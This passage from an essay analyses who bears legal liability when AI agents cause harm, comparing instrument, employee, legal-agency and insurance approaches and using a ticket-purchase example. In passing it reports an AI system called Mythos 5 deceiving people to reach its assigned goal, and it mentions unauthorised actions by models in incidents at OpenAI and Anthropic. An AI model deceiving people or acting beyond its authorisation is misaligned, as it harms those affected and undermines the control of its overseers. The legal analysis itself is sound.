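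Treating the model as an instrument only partly answers the question. If a saw blade snaps and injures a passer-by, the carpenter isn't automatically liable. The victim usually has to show that the carpenter was careless or that the saw was defective. Likewise, anyone harmed in an incident like this would have to show, for example, that the testers gave the model too much access or that the developer released it to them without adequate safeguards.

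Treating the model like an employee might seem better. Under the *Restatement*, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job. A salesman who lies to close a sale is usually acting within that scope, even if his employer told him never to lie. He is outside it if he pursues a course of his own with no intention of serving his employer. Mythos 5's deception resembles the salesman's lie because it was a means to the assigned goal.

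But this rule would work badly for a system that pursued something unrelated to its task. The more clearly the conduct was the system's own, the less its user or developer would have to pay. This is tolerable with employees because the victim can sue the employee instead. An AI agent has no money, so the victim would get nothing when the system had been hardest to control. Ayres and Balkin's approach avoids this result because a company can be careless in releasing a system that pursues something unrelated to its task.

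Fourie thinks the existing rules may not be enough when a capable system's behaviour is persistent, autonomous and hard to detect, and we can't adequately attribute it to a particular human decision. He separates legal agency from moral agency, so the law could recognise that a system can create legal consequences without considering it blameworthy. He proposes this as an addition to the existing rules, and developers, owners or deployers would keep their responsibility. He leaves open how such a system could bear duties or what should happen if it broke them.

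Separating the two kinds of agency makes sense because a company can be bound by a contract whether or not it has a conscience. The case for the extra layer is weaker. Fourie observes that nobody has ascribed the unauthorised actions in recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to a particular company or developer, but that doesn't mean nobody could. People decided which tools the models had and how closely to watch them, and they can be responsible for those decisions even if they didn't choose what the models did next. After several such incidents, developers will also find it hard to argue that they couldn't have foreseen another.

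Insurance would compensate victims more directly than a new legal status for AI would. Boddy and Joseph suggest that insurers could charge more for systems with more agency, especially in sensitive settings, and that regulators could require minimum cover. This would give companies a reason to build systems that ask before they act. But insurers would need a reliable measure of agency, and the one Boddy and Joseph propose is still untested.

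### Does acting for another require agency of one's own?

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* holds that a system must meet the minimum requirements for being an agent before it can be a delegated agent. It becomes a delegated agent through a mandate, which is an authorisation to act on somebody's behalf that the person can withdraw. The mandate is separate from ownership, which is the power to keep the system running or shut it down. In the ticket case, the woman can withdraw her permission to spend money, while the developer can switch the system off.

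Ticket machines suggest the opposite answer, because they do business for their owners and few people would call them agents. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English judge Lord Denning explained that the owner makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in.

A machine's output can count as its owner's act because the owner set the machine up for that purpose, even if the machine has no agency. A good human assistant also works out what the woman he is acting for would want in a situation she hasn't mentioned, and he passes over the $46 seat because he knows she is short of money. To act for someone in this fuller way, he must be able to represent her aims and adapt his actions to them, which is a large part of what many theories require of an agent.

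If acting for another requires only an arrangement like the ticket machine's, then the fact that AI agents buy things for millions of people is no evidence that they have agency. Courts can also keep applying the rules about instruments while philosophers disagree. If it requires the assistant's abilities, we have to test whether a system has them. For instance, we could mention to it that the woman has just lost her job, and see whether it chooses the cheaper seat. If a system reliably made such adjustments, there would be good reason to think it was acting for her, and the purchase could be its act as well as hers, just as the woman and the assistant both buy the ticket when the assistant buys it for her. A system that ignored such information would only be carrying out an order.

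Neither answer determines who should bear the loss. Employers pay for harm their employees cause, and manufacturers pay for harm their defective saws cause, though only the employees are agents. The cinema had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong, so it can keep the $46. If the developer promised a careful shopper and gave the woman no chance to confirm the payment, it should refund her. If she switched off the confirmation step herself and set no limit, her claim is much weaker.
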